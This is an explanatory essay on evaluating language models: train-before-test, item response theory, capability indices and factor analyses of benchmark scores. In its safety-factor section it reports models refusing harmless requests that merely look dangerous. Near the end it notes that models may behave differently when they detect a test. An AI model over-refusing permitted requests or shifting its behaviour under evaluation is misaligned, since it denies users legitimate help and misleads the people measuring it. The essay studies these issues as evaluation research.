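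The method could also change how developers behave if it became standard. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer decides how much to prepare for the test. The paper proves that under ordinary testing the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer could always gain by changing only its own strategy. If every model gets the same tuning, and some mild conditions hold, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality. The game is idealized, but the reasoning is plausible, because practice is worth less to a developer if the evaluator will give it to every competitor anyway.

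### Practising without a training set

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) presents a version that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question with reinforcement learning, mainly to learn what an answer should look like. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It attempts each question 32 times and is rewarded for giving the most common answer.

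The rank correlation between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. In a trial with a small model on GSM8K, the new method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. The new method was also less sensitive to arbitrary choices. Changing the fine-tuning dataset moved one model's accuracy on a mathematics test by more than 16 points, while changing the single example used in the new method moved it by less than one point.

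Training a model on test questions, even without the answers, could raise its score only on those questions. To test this, Wang and Heckel trained models this way on half of a mathematics test and scored them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

The method has a clear weakness when most of a model's answers are wrong. On a test of medical diagnosis, one model that skipped the initial example learned to answer "appendicitis" almost every time, because the training rewarded only agreement. Majority voting is also poorly suited to programming, where two correct programs may look different.

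### The model as it is, or what it could become?

Zhang and colleagues say that train-before-test measures a model's potential, and they recommend it as a complement to ordinary testing. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should care about potential. One that plans to use the model as released needs to know how well the model works now, and a ranking made after extra training could mislead it. Anyone studying a released model's harmful behaviour also needs results for the model as released, because further training might change that behaviour.

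Potential also depends partly on how the model is adapted. Train-before-test replaces each developer's choice of adaptation with one chosen by the evaluator. That makes the comparison fairer, but a different recipe could still favour different models. The random models in the federated study show the problem at its extreme, where fine-tuning supplies nearly all of the performance.

Wang and Heckel go further and suggest that many reported gains in reasoning are artifacts of familiarity with the task. Developers had reported that fine-tuned versions of one mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared after every version went through the new procedure. A few models kept their lead, notably one that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model.

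During the procedure, the base model also practised on hundreds of mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, much as developers had already trained several of its rivals. The results show that it could catch up with little further training, but they are weaker evidence that it could already reason equally well. When Wang and Heckel evaluated the two stages separately on a mathematics test, practice on many questions helped more than the single example did. That suggests the model was learning more than the format of the answers.

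### The resources behind a score

The 2021 Stanford report recommended that evaluators state what resources went into a score. This matters even more for agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the evaluators allowed at least 30 million tokens. A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may reflect the limit rather than the model's ability.

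They also need to know how the software turned the model's output into a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. The benchmarks ranked the same 10 models quite differently, with a τ of 0.29 for vulnerabilities and 0.24 for attackers. They also used incompatible rules for extracting answers, recognizing alternative names and awarding points. The paper doesn't prove that these rules caused the disagreement, but equal training alone would not remove differences in the rules. Ai2's olmo-eval records the configuration of every run with its results, which at least makes such differences possible to find.

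Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much harder for outsiders to check. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that this count includes post-training.

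The error matters because an estimate that is too high credits computing power with gains that came from better methods. But Kaplan's statement doesn't correct every estimate. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the forum post that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained its Mythos model with around 10²⁷ operations. He based this on the company's overall supply of computing power, and Kaplan's statement neither confirms nor refutes it.

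Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Such figures can show the public where a company's resources go, but to compare two models fairly, an evaluator would need separate totals for each model's pretraining and post-training. A ceiling that applies to "most" models does not provide those totals.

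## Can many test scores reveal a model's underlying abilities?

Equal preparation makes scores fairer to compare, but a score is still a result on one test. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model is good at mathematics. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits like openness to experience, which nobody can observe directly. They ask how well a test measures what its designers say it measures, which they call its construct validity.

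Evaluators can check whether scores reveal an underlying ability by comparing tests with each other. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly if both measure mathematical ability. They should also agree with each other more than either agrees with a history quiz. If all three agree equally well, some models are better at tests in general, and the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Evaluators can also check predictive validity, as the 2021 Stanford report asked, by testing whether a measurement predicts results they haven't yet collected.

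### The objection to general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any benchmark can measure general ability. They compare benchmarks such as GLUE to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly holds everything in the world. Grover walks through its odd selection of rooms, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. They argue that a benchmark is likewise a finite set of specific examples from a particular context, so a high score can't establish something as broad as "language understanding". They object to the sweeping claims people base on benchmarks, but don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

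This seems logically right, and it applies equally to exams for people. Employers still learn something from exam results because people who do well on one exam tend to do well on others. How far the same holds for language models is an empirical question.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 papers that presented new or substantially changed benchmarks, and recorded what each benchmark was for, how it worked and what evidence its designers gave.

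| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. These figures depend partly on judgement. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers a second time, the reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The share that used statistics is probably more reliable than the share with contested definitions, because the use of statistics is easier to check.

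Among their eight recommendations, Bean and colleagues say that test designers should define what they are measuring, including what they leave out, and measure its parts separately. Designers should also keep other skills from affecting the score, for example by checking whether a model failed only because it couldn't produce a strict answer format. They should choose questions that represent the full range of the task and explain the limits of any data they reuse. For instance, students take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers.

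### Estimating ability from answers

A latent ability is one that evaluators infer from the pattern of scores on many tests. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, infers it from answers to individual questions. A common version gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. The table compares two questions with the same difficulty:

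| Ability θ | Question with a = 1.5, b = 1 | Question with a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 62% |

The first question separates weak models from strong ones much better than the second. The evaluator starts with only a grid of right and wrong answers, and a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the grid. Correct answers to questions with high discrimination then count for more.

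The formula also shows how much information a question provides. This is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For the first question in the table, it is 0.56 for a model with an ability of 1 and 0.34 for a model with an ability of 0. An adaptive test uses this measure and the model's answers so far to choose each new question. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

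### One scale for models that took different tests

Benchmarks become too easy and fall out of use, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues described this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much as item response theory does for each question.

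Models that have taken several benchmarks connect the rest. In an invented example, let both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| Model | Score on benchmark X | Score on benchmark Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – | 1 |
| B | – | 73% | 3 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |

Model C took both tests, and its results show that Y is two units harder than X. If we set X's difficulty at 0, Y's is 2. A and B have the same score, but B earned it on the harder test, so its ability is two units higher. We would expect B to score about 95% on X. The real calculation uses many models and benchmarks and also estimates the slopes. Unlike HELM's mean win rate, a model's estimated ability doesn't directly depend on how many other models it beats.

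The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores have meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On September 1, 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Using data from that date, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

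Small differences on the index mean little. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, was 0.8 points behind Claude Fable 5, and each score had a 90% interval more than 5 points wide. Like HELM, the index scores the versions that developers release, so it can't measure the base model separately.

### Is there one general ability?

A single index makes most sense if a single ability explains most of the differences between models. Factor analysis can test this. It looks for a small number of hidden factors that would account for the correlations between test scores. In the simplest version, with one factor:

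score on a test = loading × factor + error

A test's loading is how strongly it is linked to the factor. If every variable is on a standard scale, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance between models on the first test and 0.8² = 64% on the second. When one factor can't reproduce the correlations, the analyst adds more factors.

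Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 popular capability benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explained more than half of the variance on each benchmark. The researchers called this strong evidence of a general capability, but said it also suggested that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A different set of tests might therefore give a different result.

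Safety tests give a different picture. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete scores for 134 models on their eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

- Refusal strictness. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. The correlations between the harmful-request scores and the score for answering harmless requests were between −0.67 and −0.77.
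- Truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- Contextual harm, which rests mainly on two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.58.

An average of the eight scores would therefore hide a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The evidence for the contextual harm factor is weaker. One of the checks on the number of factors supported only two. The two benchmarks behind this factor are also the only ones in the study scored by matching strings of text, so their correlation may partly reflect the scoring method.

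### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, argues that general factors are often proxies for model size. He cites earlier work by Burnell and colleagues that hinted at this. They found three factors in HELM's results for 29 models, and the largest correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on very different tests will rise together in a sample that includes both tiny and huge models.

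Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the explained variance, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, his "structured capabilities model" includes model size as an influence on each ability and assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. In this analysis, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

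Kearns's results don't quite support his conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve apparently broke up the dominant factor. The three new factors also still followed model size. When he removed the effect of size from the puzzle scores, the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of what the puzzles have in common is not explained by the number of parameters. Some of the remainder could come from the amount of training text, which he did not include.

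A link between a factor and model size would not prove that the factor is unreal, since larger models may do better because they have more general ability. Kearns does show that the number and strength of the factors depend on technical choices, and that a big first factor is weak evidence for any particular theory of what models can do.

### What individual questions measure

A single score for a whole benchmark can hide differences between its questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, extends item response theory to several abilities at once. Each question has a separate discrimination for each ability, so a question might depend heavily on one and hardly at all on another. Ai2 fitted the method to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what each benchmark was for. Two main dimensions emerged, which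 Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

Most benchmarks matched their intended purpose, but there were revealing exceptions:

- BBQ, the test of social bias that HELM used, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. One question concerns a grandson and grandfather who are trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what. A low score may therefore reflect poor comprehension as well as prejudice.
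- WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and rewards a model for not providing it. Models that reasoned better got lower scores, so a model could look safe on WMDP because it was incapable.
- HarmBench includes requests for phishing emails and requests for copyrighted song lyrics. The phishing requests were closely related to safety, but the lyrics requests much less so.

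With this information, a designer can report different kinds of question separately. The method finds patterns in the answers, but people name the dimensions, so the names are still an interpretation. Ai2 found one safety dimension where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors. The results can differ because the two teams used different tests, and Ai2 also included six reasoning benchmarks.

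### Do the estimates predict anything new?

The best test of an estimated ability is whether it predicts results not used to estimate it. Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated its analysis, but this shows only that the result is stable. The short safety tests did predict scores for models the researchers had held back, though only on the same benchmarks.

Kearns tried something harder. He hid one of his 19 kinds of puzzle and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. To learn how those abilities related to the hidden puzzle, he used the lowest 80% of the scores on it, and then he predicted the highest 20%. He repeated this for every kind of puzzle and compared three methods:

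| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal component analysis, a similar method with no error term | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that used other test scores predicted scores better than size alone on all 19 puzzles, which is good evidence that test scores contain information about a model beyond its size. The advantage of Kearns's method over the other is doubtful, because it won on only 12 of the 19 puzzles, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the advantage came from a single puzzle. All the puzzles also came from one multiple-choice benchmark, so predicting a model's score on a hidden one is much easier than predicting how the model will perform at work.

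Haznitrama and colleagues gave 10 models a set of tests adapted from psychological tests for people. The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But for one test, in which a model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, the correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but the example illustrates the problem Raji and colleagues raised, because statistics can't reveal an ability that no test in the collection measures.

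Combining many test scores can't reliably correct for contaminated tests either. It reduces independent errors, such as those caused by a confusing question in one benchmark. But if a developer's training data contains questions from many benchmarks, the errors all raise the model's scores and make it appear more able than it is. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected at least 80% of cases in which they had told models to be extra cautious on selected questions, but a subtler change could go undetected.

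### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

Machine learning researchers have advanced the field by competing on benchmarks, despite the benchmarks' flaws. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind train-before-test, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts the critics' main complaints, including that researchers tune their models to the tests and that the scores distort the picture of ability. But he argues that benchmarks succeeded because model rankings carried over to new data even though the scores did not.

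His main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets. Researchers built a dataset of the same size, called ImageNot, from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A researcher could therefore use ImageNet to choose the better design without knowing how accurate it would be on other datasets.

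Raji and colleagues objected to treating a benchmark score as proof of general ability, and Hardt's evidence gives no reason to do that. The evidence does counter the claim that benchmarks are useless, but Raji and colleagues never made that claim. Koyejo makes a similar point about the wider dispute in *Compass and certificate*. Critics and defenders of benchmarks often misunderstand each other because they have different uses in mind, and a test that is good for guiding research may still be inadequate for certifying that a product is ready.

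Hardt also thinks rankings are less dependable for language models than they were for ImageNet models. Researchers generally trained ImageNet models on the same data, but the training data for language models is unknown, so a model may rank higher because it is better prepared for the test. Train-before-test addresses this problem. Rankings that combine many tasks can also change when someone adds a weak model, as happened with HELM. He adds that the newest models are becoming too capable for people to grade, and that using other models as judges introduces the judges' biases. When the model under test is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction for those biases helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.
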